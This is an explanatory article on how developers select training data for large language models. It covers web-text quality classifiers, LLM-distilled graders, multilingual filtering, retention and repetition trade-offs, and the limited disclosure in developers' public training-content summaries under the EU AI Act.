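# Data curation for frontier language models: quality classifiers, expert labelling and contracted annotation

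## Where data is selected in the making of a language model

Data curation means choosing, cleaning and labelling the material used to train an AI model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text, and their developers discard most of the text they could use. Developers also discard many of the answers their models write during training, and pay people to judge which answers are better.

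Good data selection can save a lot of computation. For *DataComp-LM*, a public project on filtering web text, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a small, strictly chosen share of the web. Across 53 tests, it scored almost as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size that took 6.6 times as much computation to train.

### The stages of training

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and English averages roughly four tokens for every three words. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training feeds the model real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

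Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Li and colleagues extracted 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, from its pages dated before 2023.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers add those habits in three later stages, together called post-training:

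- **Imitation.** The model trains on example answers, written by people or by other models, with the same next-token procedure as before.
- **Training on preferences.** Judges compare two or more answers to the same prompt, and the records of which answer they preferred (preference data) push the model towards the kind of answer they chose.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more probable.

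Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists instruction-tuning data, human-preference data and reinforcement-learning data. These categories overlap in practice. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning. That fits a common arrangement in which developers first train a reward model, which predicts how good a judge would find an answer, and then use it to rate answers.

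### Selection as one operation

Selection has the same four parts at every stage: a pool of all the candidate documents or answers, a scorer that gives each candidate a number or a verdict, a rule that uses these scores to decide which candidates to keep, and the retained set of those kept.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write this out for web pages. Let s(x) be the score of page x, between 0 and 1, and let C(s) be the share of the pool that scores s or lower. Page x is kept if C(s(x)) ≥ 1 − k, where k is the retention fraction, the chosen share of the pool to keep. With k at 10%, a page is kept only if at least 90% of the pool scores no higher than it does. The rule is relative, so a page kept from a low-scoring pool could be dropped from a higher-scoring one. The choice of k also determines how much text remains, since a pool of D tokens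 yields about k × D tokens.

At other stages, a developer can keep every answer that passes a test, or generate several answers to a prompt and keep only the best, which is called rejection sampling. In reinforcement learning, the developer need not discard any answers, because each answer's score can determine how much, and in which direction, that answer changes the model's parameters.

There are three main kinds of scorer. A quality classifier is a small trained model that scores each document, usually by how closely it resembles a reference set, a small collection of texts that the developer treats as good examples. A verifier is a program or model that checks whether a model's answer is correct, for instance by running code against tests. An annotator is a human judge whom the developer pays to write, label, compare or grade data.

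The size of the pool largely determines which kind of selection is practical. A person who spent one minute on each of the 200 billion documents in *DataComp-LM*, working without a break, would need about 380,000 years. People therefore judge web text only indirectly, through models they have trained or instructed.

### One web page and one answer

Suppose a hobby baker publishes a web page on why bread dough rises. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages, fetches it, and another program extracts the readable text from the page's code. In tests by Li and colleagues, training on text from two careful extractors produced better models than training on the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies. Hand-written rules then remove pages that are in the wrong language, come from blocked addresses, have an unsuitable length or are full of repetition. Another program removes duplicates, and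 the quality classifier then scores the pages that remain.

Out of every 1,000 documents in the *DataComp-LM* pool, about 199 passed the rules and 137 remained after duplicates were removed. *DataComp-LM* then kept the tenth that its classifier scored highest, which was 14 documents. If the baker's page is among them, it goes into pretraining.

The reference set for that classifier combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A clear account of yeast and gluten would have a fair chance of being selected. Human judgement influenced the selection indirectly, through Reddit readers' votes on the posts.

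After pretraining, a model might be asked how much flour a recipe needs if its 350 grams of water should weigh 70% as much as the flour. The model writes eight answers, and a verifier compares each with the known result, 500 grams. The developer then keeps the correct answers or rewards them in reinforcement learning. The question of why a particular loaf collapsed has no known result to check against, so an annotator, perhaps a professional baker, reads two answers and picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which can then rate millions of answers that no person will read.

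To select web pages, people first grade a small number of examples. Developers then prompt a large language model to grade pages, check its grades against the human ones, and use it to grade several hundred thousand more. They train a small classifier to reproduce those grades and run it over billions of pages. Each step applies the original judgement to more pages at a lower cost per page, but a mistake in the prompt or a bias peculiar to the LLM grader affects every page the classifier scores. Pipelines differ in how many of these steps they use. Nait Saada and colleagues note that the reference set can come from people or from a sufficiently good language model.

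Developers also train new models on the outputs of earlier ones. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic training data. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. An annotator's preference that shaped GPT-5.6 can therefore influence Astra through text that GPT-5.6 generated.

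### Measuring what a choice does

Researchers judge a filtered dataset by training a model on it and running benchmarks, because nobody can tell from reading the data how good a model it will produce. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard way of scoring. MMLU, one of the best known, has four-option multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, so blind guessing earns 25%. To put different tests on one scale, Li and colleagues rescale accuracy as (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which makes guessing 0 and a perfect score 1. An MMLU accuracy of 29.2% becomes 0.056.

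The near-tie with Llama 3 8B is suggestive, but the two models differed in more than their training text. To isolate the effect of one choice, researchers run an ablation, in which they train models that are identical except for that choice. Li and colleagues did this for the reference set, the examples of good text, using models with 6.9 billion parameters and keeping the top 10% of documents each time. The average rescaled score over 22 tasks was 41.0% with the instruction answers and Reddit posts as the reference set, 35.7% with Wikipedia, and 37.5% with a mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages like the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

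On MMLU the same models scored between 24.4% and 29.2%, and most did little better than guessing. A benchmark that is too hard for a small model cannot show which dataset is better, so the 22-task average is more informative. Li and colleagues also lacked the compute to repeat enough runs to measure random variation in scores, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence that one dataset is better.

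### What leading developers disclose

The largest developers publish almost none of this. With each major model they release a system card or model card, a document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on the selection of training data, which states that the datasets were diverse and that a processing pipeline filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Elsewhere, OpenAI credits improvements in the model's behaviour partly to the composition of its pretraining data and to grading during reinforcement learning, but describes neither.

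Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages, with less than one page on training data. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic data, and describes the filtering methods as "including deduplication and classification". It also states that crowd workers help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but not how many workers there are or how many judgements they make. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes "quality filtering" in a list of processing steps without further detail. Neither card identifies the reference set, retention fraction or reward model the developer used.

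Li and colleagues released their data pool, the data they kept from it, their software and their trained models. They also released results from 416 experiments, including those for methods that did worse.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form. The duty extends to open-source models, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Providers who continue training a released model must update the summary at least every six months. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market.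 The Commission's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

Providers must publish a summary of a model's training content when the model enters the EU market, but compliance came late. Google dates Gemini 3 Pro's market entry to November 2025 and the first version of its summary to July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated three days before enforcement began. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

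In its completed form, OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for GPT-6 Astra, names Common Crawl as a source, and mentions data that vendors and "experienced professionals" created. Anthropic reports the same size band for Claude Opus 5 and adds that part of its corpus comes from physical texts it acquired. But the bands are very wide. The middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and the top one has no upper limit. The template also calls for a list of the websites that supplied the most data, as Pinsent Masons, another law firm, pointed out before the duty began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all listed categories of site instead of names.

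The template mainly concerns where data came from rather than how it was selected. Its section on processing covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content, with an optional box for anything else. OpenAI and Anthropic both marked that box as not applicable. The vagueness is partly deliberate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the level of detail as a balance between disclosure and protecting trade secrets.

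Researchers at Trinity College Dublin grade the summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). They assess "transparency", which is whether the information is clear, accurate and consistent, and "usefulness", which is whether people with a stake in the data, such as copyright holders, can act on it. In their running tally, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, they count 80 published summaries and 46 models that in their view lack a required one.

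| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |

The researchers who assigned the grades want fuller disclosure, and they graded documents rather than datasets. But strict grading can't easily explain the gap between the open projects in the top three rows and the large commercial developers below them, because all of them filled in the same template.

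California has a comparable law, AB 2013, which asks for high-level summaries of training datasets. xAI, the developer of Grok, is contesting it in a federal appeals court, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

### What follows for the evidence

Most public measurements of selection therefore come from open research, on models far smaller than the ones people use. Nait Saada and colleagues ran their main experiments on models with 350 million parameters, and relied mostly on a test of easy science questions because models that small can beat chance on it. Li and colleagues trained models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Their largest standard run takes 7,300 hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI training. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors, which could supply that many processor-hours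 in under five minutes.

Li and colleagues compared ten ways of building a dataset and found that scores from small models correlated with scores from models of 6.9 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.885 for models of 412 million parameters and 0.919 for models of 1.4 billion. A method that does best at small scale will therefore probably still do best with some hundreds of times more compute. Li and colleagues expect this to hold for frontier models but have not tested it. Their benchmarks also do not cover safety, fairness or languages other than English, and their models were comparatively weak at code and mathematics.

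Supply is also a difficulty. Removing all near-duplicates shrinks the retained set in *DataComp-LM* to about 1 trillion tokens, while OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion. The companies may start from a larger pool, keep a larger share of it, add other sources or repeat text, but neither has published the proportions.

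## How a classifier for web text quality is built

Developers build quality classifiers in two main ways. A reference-set classifier estimates how likely a page is to have come from a chosen collection of good texts rather than from the ordinary web. A distilled grader predicts the grade that a large language model would give the page. OpenAI built a reference-set classifier for GPT-3 in 2020, and open research on distilled graders began to grow quickly in 2024. Later work has mostly combined the two, scored units other than the page, or extended both methods from English to other languages.

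### Preparing the pool

Either kind of classifier needs clean text to score. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes this stage in unusual detail. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, built FineWeb from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, each a separate crawl of the web. To compare extraction methods, they trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens. Like Li and colleagues, they got better models from a careful extractor than from Common Crawl's ready-made text, which contains too much boilerplate, such as menus. They then filtered the text for language, blocked sites and repetition, which left 36 trillion tokens.

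The next step removes near-duplicate pages with a method called MinHash. A program lists every run of five consecutive words in each page and applies 112 hash functions, each of which turns a run into a number. For each function, it records the smallest number the page produces. The smallest numbers for two pages match on any given function with probability J, where J is the number of runs the pages have in common divided by the number of distinct runs in both. The program divides the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% when J is 0.75 and 5% when J is 0.5.

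Removing more duplicates did not produce better training text. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on 350 billion of them did little better than models trained on text that still had its duplicates. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth that remained made worse training data than the nine tenths they had removed, and it contained more adverts and lists of keywords. This is probably because useful pages stay online for years, so the program deleted old copies when it found newer ones, while junk that appeared only once stayed in. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced clearly better models. Further rules, such as dropping pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation, reduced FineWeb to its final 15 trillion tokens.

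### Examples, features and fitting

A reference-set classifier is trained on positive examples from the reference set and negative examples that are usually random pages from the pool. Some of these random pages are excellent, so some labels are wrong, but the method works as long as most of the web is worse than the reference set.

The developer then turns each text into numbers, called features. The most common tool is fastText, a free program from Facebook's researchers. It assigns a list of numbers, or vector, to each word, and can do the same for pairs of neighbouring words and for fragments of words. It represents a page by the average of these vectors, x. A logistic regression converts the average into a score between 0 and 1:

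s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w, b and the word vectors so that positive examples score close to 1 and negative ones close to 0. Because fastText represents a page as an average of vectors, it ignores word order beyond neighbouring pairs, so shuffling the sentences of a sound argument barely changes its score. It is fast enough to score billions of pages on ordinary processors.

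The main alternative is an embedding, a vector that a pretrained language model computes for a whole passage, so each word's contribution depends on its context. A logistic regression or a small neural network converts the embedding into a score. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) used an embedding model with 279 million parameters that reads only the first 512 tokens of a page. Computing embeddings for 20 languages took about 4,000 hours on an H100 processor. After that, training a classifier took minutes, and filtering five languages took about 60 hours of ordinary processor time.

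The evidence on which features work better is mixed. Li and colleagues compared several filters by training models of 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens. Models trained on data selected by a classifier on embeddings had an average rescaled score of 27.2% over 22 tasks. Perplexity filtering, which keeps pages whose words a language model rates as probable, reached 29.0%, and fastText beat both. Messmer and colleagues found that embeddings beat fastText in Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish, using models of about 1 billion parameters trained on 70 and 119 billion tokens. Data selected by a small network on embeddings had an average rank of 4.35 across their benchmarks (lower is better), compared with 7.17 for fastText and 8.72 for unfiltered data. The two experiments used different embedding models, examples and languages, so they don't settle the question.

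Messmer and colleagues also tried scoring pages only by how close their embeddings were to the positive examples, with no negative examples. With the same positives, this method ranked 8.79, no better than leaving the data unfiltered. A classifier seems to need examples of ordinary web text as well as good text.

### From GPT-3's filter to DCLM's

OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3 with a logistic regression classifier. Its positive examples were Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, and its negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the filter selected pages partly at random rather than by a fixed cut-off. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones, and kept the page if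 the number exceeded 1 minus the classifier's score for that page.

In the version of the distribution used by NumPy, a standard software library, a random draw exceeds t with probability (1 + t)^−α. Here t is 1 − s, so a page with score s survives with probability (2 − s)^−α. OpenAI set α to 9. A page that scores 1 always survives, a page at 0.9 has a 42% chance, a page at 0.5 has a 2.6% chance, and a page at 0 has one chance in 512. The rule favours pages that resemble the reference set but still keeps some of the others.

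How much text this rule keeps depends on how the scores are spread. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset whose builders copied the rule with their own fastText classifier, reports that 6.0% of Common Crawl text remains when α is 9 and 23.9% when α is 3. The builders chose 3 because it kept as much text as they needed. OpenAI's filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. OpenAI then favoured the reference texts again when training GPT-3. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average, but through less than half of the filtered web text.

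OpenAI published no ablation of this filter and, as *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) points out, released neither the data nor the models, so outsiders had to rebuild it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes one reconstruction, trained on 240 million words from the reference collections and 240 million from Common Crawl. This classifier assigned 91.7% of test documents to the right source, while always guessing Common Crawl would have been right for about 69%. The result shows that the two sources are easy to tell apart, but not whether the score measures quality.

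In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li and colleagues kept the basic design of GPT-3's filter but replaced the encyclopedia and books in its reference set with instruction-style answers and Reddit explanations. They also replaced the random draw with a rule that keeps a fixed 10% of documents. In their ablation on models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 138 billion tokens, the new reference set gave an average score across 22 tasks 3.5 points higher than a set like GPT-3's. This may be partly because benchmarks consist of questions, and the new reference set consists largely of answers to questions.

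### Three pages scored

Three invented pages illustrate how the scores and the two rules for keeping pages work. The first is an explanation, "Dough rises because yeast turns sugar into gas." The second is a diary entry, "We queued at the bakery on Saturday and it rained." The third is an advertisement, "Buy bread makers now! Free shipping, click here."

Suppose a fastText-style classifier has only four words or word pairs from each page in its vocabulary. Multiplying each one's vector by w gives it a single weight. In the explanation, the weights are +4 for "because", +5 for "rises because", +2 for "yeast turns" and +1 for "into gas", which average 3. If b is zero, the score is 1 / (1 + e^−3), or 0.95. In the diary, the weights are −1 for "we", +1 for "bakery", −3 for "on Saturday" and −1 for "it rained". In the advert, they are +2 for "bread", −3 for "buy", −5 for "click here" and −6 for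 "free shipping". Suppose also that 90% of the pool scores 0.60 or lower, so the cut-off for keeping the top tenth is 0.60.

| Page | Average weight | Score | Top-tenth rule | Chance of survival under GPT-3's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 3 | 0.95 | Keep | 66% |
| Diary | −1 | 0.27 | Drop | 0.7% |
| Advert | −3 | 0.05 | Drop | 0.2% |

Out of 1,000 pages like the diary, the top-tenth rule would keep none and GPT-3's rule would keep about seven. GPT-3's rule would also discard a third of the pages like the explanation.

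### Distilling an LLM grader

A reference-set classifier can only favour text that resembles an existing collection, whereas a distilled grader lets the developer describe the desired text in words. Developers had already used the technique for Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3, but with private datasets. Penedo and colleagues used it publicly to make FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb.

Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, first graded 460,000 random pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The prompt used an additive scale, in which the model builds up the score one criterion at a time. This worked better than asking for a single overall rating. The prompt also focused on primary and middle school knowledge, because the model might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

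Penedo and colleagues then trained a small model to reproduce the grades. They computed an embedding for each page and fitted a linear regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. They used 410,000 of the graded pages for fitting and 50,000 for testing. They then ran the small model over all of FineWeb, rounded its outputs to whole numbers and kept pages that scored 3 or more, so an output of 2.6 was enough. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the pool.

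On the held-back pages, the small model's keep-or-drop decisions had an F1 score of 82% against Llama's. F1 combines the share of the model's kept pages that Llama also kept with the share of Llama's kept pages that the model also kept. If the two shares were similar, Llama would have dropped roughly one in five of the pages the model kept. The test treats Llama's grades as correct, so it cannot detect Llama's own mistakes.

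For the main ablation, Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Replacing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over guessing grew by half. Accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%. Both benchmarks test the kind of knowledge that the prompt was written to select. Stricter cut-offs lowered performance on other tests, such as HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, so the team chose a cut-off of 3 as a compromise.

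Developers use a small model because of the cost of grading with a large one. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process one token, so a grader with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. This estimate assumes that an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, and that an average page has 700 tokens.

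| Task | Tokens | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model grades 460,000 pages | 320 million | 31 | $62 |
| Small model scores all of FineWeb | 15 trillion | 6,000 | $12,000 |
| Large model grades all of FineWeb | 15 trillion | 1.5 million | $2.9 million |

Penedo and colleagues reported the 6,000 hours, and the other times are estimates that leave out the grading prompt and the grader's written reasoning. Including these could easily double the estimates. Even so, the small model is more than 200 times cheaper than the large one. FineWeb's ablation models, more than 70 of them, took about 80,000 hours in total, so grading the whole pool with Llama was not feasible for that project. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing could afford $3 million, but it might hesitate to pay about $47 million to grade the 240 trillion tokens in the DCLM pool, and to pay again each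 time someone improved the prompt.

### Ensembles, lines and trees

The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers select different text, and models trained on the two datasets have different strengths. Messmer and colleagues trained models of about 1 billion parameters on 119 billion tokens from each dataset. The FineWeb-Edu model scored higher on the harder ARC questions, with 38.5% against 35.3%. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the DCLM model scored 12.4% and the FineWeb-Edu model 3.2%. The datasets' makers also extracted and deduplicated the text differently, so the classifiers may not account for all of the difference in scores.

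For its Nemotron-CC dataset, Nvidia combined DCLM's classifier with two distilled graders in an ensemble, to get the benefits of both kinds of classifier. It ranked every page under each classifier and used the highest of the three ranks, so a page needed only one favourable score. This suited Nvidia's aim of keeping more text than a single strict filter would.

Scoring whole pages discards good text on messy pages and keeps clutter on good ones. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) scored each line instead. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to label 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents, either as clean or with a description of the problem. The model generated 547 different descriptions, which the researchers edited and grouped into eight categories, including advertising, contact details and navigation menus. About 86% of lines ended up labelled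 clean, and the rest had problems even though FineWeb had already been filtered with many rules. Two people checked 726 of the labels, and their agreement with the model averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Henriksson and colleagues then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over 10 billion tokens of FineWeb. A loose threshold removed 8% of the text and a strict one 25%. They trained five models of 124 million parameters on each version of the data, all for the same number of steps. Models trained on either filtered version matched the best HellaSwag score of those trained on unfiltered data about a third sooner, and finished higher. The paper reports a final gain of 0.1 points, but accuracy for all the models ranged only from about 0.24 to 0.31, so the gain can't be 0.1 on that scale and its size is unclear. They also didn't compare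 the filters with removing the same number of lines at random. The results are early evidence for line-level filtering, from a single benchmark and very small models.

A third variant does without the small model. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, most of them at Google, sorted pages into a tree of clusters, with broad groups at the top and narrow groups of similar pages further down. Their method starts at the top and works as follows:

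1. An LLM grades 100 random pages from a cluster.
2. If the average grade is high enough, the method keeps the whole cluster. If it is low enough, the method discards the whole cluster.
3. If the average falls in between, the method splits the cluster into its smaller parts and repeats the process on each.

The grader therefore grades many pages from mixed clusters and few from clusters that are uniformly good or bad. Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that the average quality of the pages kept and discarded stays within √(log(1.3K/δ)/N) of the chosen thresholds, where N is the number of pages graded per cluster, K is the number of clusters in the final division and δ is the accepted chance of error. This guarantee is weak at practical settings. With 100 gradings per cluster, 1,000 clusters and a 5% chance of error, the margin is 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is larger than both thresholds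 they used with FineWeb-Edu's prompt (0.1 and 0.2). Their experiments used a less cautious statistical estimate, so the support for the method comes from its experimental results rather than the proof.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained models of 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets. Filtering improved average benchmark scores by 1% to 5% relative to unfiltered data. With the same prompt, the tree method beat FineWeb-Edu's classifier at the two smaller sizes and roughly tied with it at 4 billion. They call this comparison inconclusive because the tree method used grades from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model than the Llama 3 model whose grades trained FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The tree method also needs far more grading. It evaluated less than 10% of the text, but evaluating a tenth of FineWeb would require about 600 million gradings,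 about 1,300 times as many as FineWeb-Edu used.

### Languages other than English

The early classifiers were built for English, which accounts for less than half of the web. Messmer and colleagues extended the reference-set method by training a separate classifier for each of 20 languages. For each language, they used up to 80,000 positive examples from multilingual collections of instructions, conversations and exam questions, and an equal number of random web pages as negatives. In English, Chinese, German and French, a model of about 1 billion parameters trained on about 20 billion filtered tokens matched one trained on 119 billion unfiltered tokens.

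The researchers included questions from MMLU among the classifier's positive examples and also used MMLU as a test. The language models never trained on those questions directly, but the classifier could have favoured web pages that quote them. To check, the researchers removed every page that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark and trained again. The advantage on MMLU shrank from 3.7 points to 1.7 in English and from 1.9 to 1.6 in French. Leaked questions may therefore explain part of the English gain, although differences this small can also arise by chance.

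Many languages have too few good examples to train a separate classifier for each. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues trained a single classifier on examples from many languages (*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, 2026). This is possible because multilingual embedding models give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, whatever the language. They tested it by training models with 1 billion parameters on 103 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy when each classifier kept the top 10% of pages.

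| Language | No classifier | Classifier for that language | Pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.4% |
| Spanish | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| French | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.6% |

A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic did even better on French pages, at 41.5%. Turki and colleagues take this as evidence that signs of quality carry over between distant languages. They also acknowledge that the classifier may instead have learned formatting common to the positive examples, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles. Changing only the random training sample moved the French average by 0.8 points, more than the 0.6-point gap between the Nordic and French classifiers, so it is safer to conclude that a classifier trained on other languages works about as well as one trained on the target language.

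The same study tried harder negative examples. Random web pages are often obvious junk, so a classifier can succeed by learning to recognise broken text. Turki and colleagues took their negatives from pages that a first classifier had ranked between the middle and the top quarter of the pool, which are typically fluent but uninformative. A second classifier trained on these raised the French average from 40.9% to 41.7%, a gain that is also about the size of the random variation. For the pooled classifier, harder negatives added 0.8 points in French and 0.3 in Spanish, so the direction is at least consistent.

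Researchers can use translation to distil English quality classifiers into a multilingual one. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English, which took about 750 H100 hours. They scored the translations with the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, then trained a small network to predict those scores from embeddings of the original pages. The trained network needs no translation, and its scores mostly agreed with those of LLM graders, even in languages outside the 100.

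For models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, filtering with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier raised the average score from 38.5% on unfiltered data to 41.4%. The best existing multilingual classifier reached 41.2%. At 8 billion parameters the gain was much smaller, from 52.9% to 53.4% with the adapted DCLM classifier. These larger models used the filtered text only for their last 63 billion tokens, after training on 9.5 trillion tokens, so the smaller gain does not show that filtering matters less for larger models.

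English classifiers might favour pages about English-speaking countries. Sabolčec and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter models on CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs around the world. The model trained on data from the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 61.6%, against 61.4% for the model trained on data from the multilingual classifier that had learned from native examples. When they trained the adapted classifier on English pages alone, the score fell to 59.3%.

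## How much filtered text to keep

A strict cut-off raises the average quality of the text a developer keeps but leaves less of it. This hardly matters for a short training run, because enough text remains. A long run can use up the retained text and start repeating it, and a model gains less from a page with each repetition. The developer then has to choose between repeating good pages and adding weaker ones.

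### Counting the repeats

Suppose the pool holds 20 trillion tokens and the developer has enough compute to train on 15 trillion, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The number of passes through the retained text is T / (k × D), where T is the number of training tokens, k the fraction of the pool retained and D the size of the pool in tokens. Keeping 10% leaves 2 trillion tokens and requires 7.5 passes, while keeping 30% leaves 6 trillion and requires 2.5.

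*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia's paper on its web dataset, cites research by Niklas Muennighoff and others in which repeating text brought diminishing returns after about four passes. By that standard, the developer in the example should keep at least 19% of the pool, since 15 / (4 × 20) is about 0.19.

Near-duplicates make the true number of repeats higher. Only about 1 trillion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens are distinct, and Su and colleagues report 0.2 trillion distinct tokens out of 1.3 trillion for FineWeb-Edu. Counting duplicates, a run of 15 trillion tokens would make about four passes over DCLM's data, but it would go through the distinct text about 15 times, compared with 75 times for FineWeb-Edu.

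### Repeating good text or adding weaker text

Early evidence that the best cut-off depends on the length of training came from models that match images with captions. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) compared training on a pool of 128 million captioned images with training on only the tenth that a popular filter kept. After 128 million training samples, average accuracy over 18 tasks was 7.5% higher with the filter. After about 450 million samples, when each retained image had been used more than 30 times, accuracy was higher without the filter.

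"Scaling Laws for Data Filtering" models the error after n samples as a × n^b + d, where b is negative and a more negative b means faster learning. Repeating the data moves b towards zero. After k repeats it is b × (1/2)^(k/τ), where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. Filtered data starts with a more negative b, but its b shrinks sooner because a smaller set repeats more often. The paper's models learn by comparing each image with many captions at once, so the point at which unfiltered data overtakes filtered data does not carry over to language models.

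A similar test on text favoured filtering. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared DCLM's final dataset with the pool, ten times larger, that its classifier had selected it from. At several compute budgets, up to ten passes through the filtered text gave better models than one pass through the larger pool, for the same amount of training. The result depended on raising the weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters slightly towards zero at every step, which discourages memorisation. The table shows average rescaled scores over 22 tasks for models of 12.6 billion parameters, all trained on 252 billion tokens of filtered text.

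| Passes | Distinct tokens | Score, default weight decay | Score, best weight decay tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2% | 53.9% |
| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9% | 52.3% |

Training for ten passes therefore lowered the score by 2.7 points compared with fresh text of the same quality, and by more than twice that without the adjustment. Fang and colleagues expected the larger pool to give better results eventually if compute became much more plentiful than data, because a developer could repeat the larger pool too.

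In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested that case. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from raw Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models on the sample and each version for as long as their compute allowed or until gains levelled off. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted held-out text better after training on the whole sample than on any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of this for four of the five filters. Even adding documents with shuffled words usually improved a model with 330 million parameters once it had trained on about 11 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process bad text separately from good text, while in a small model the two interfere.

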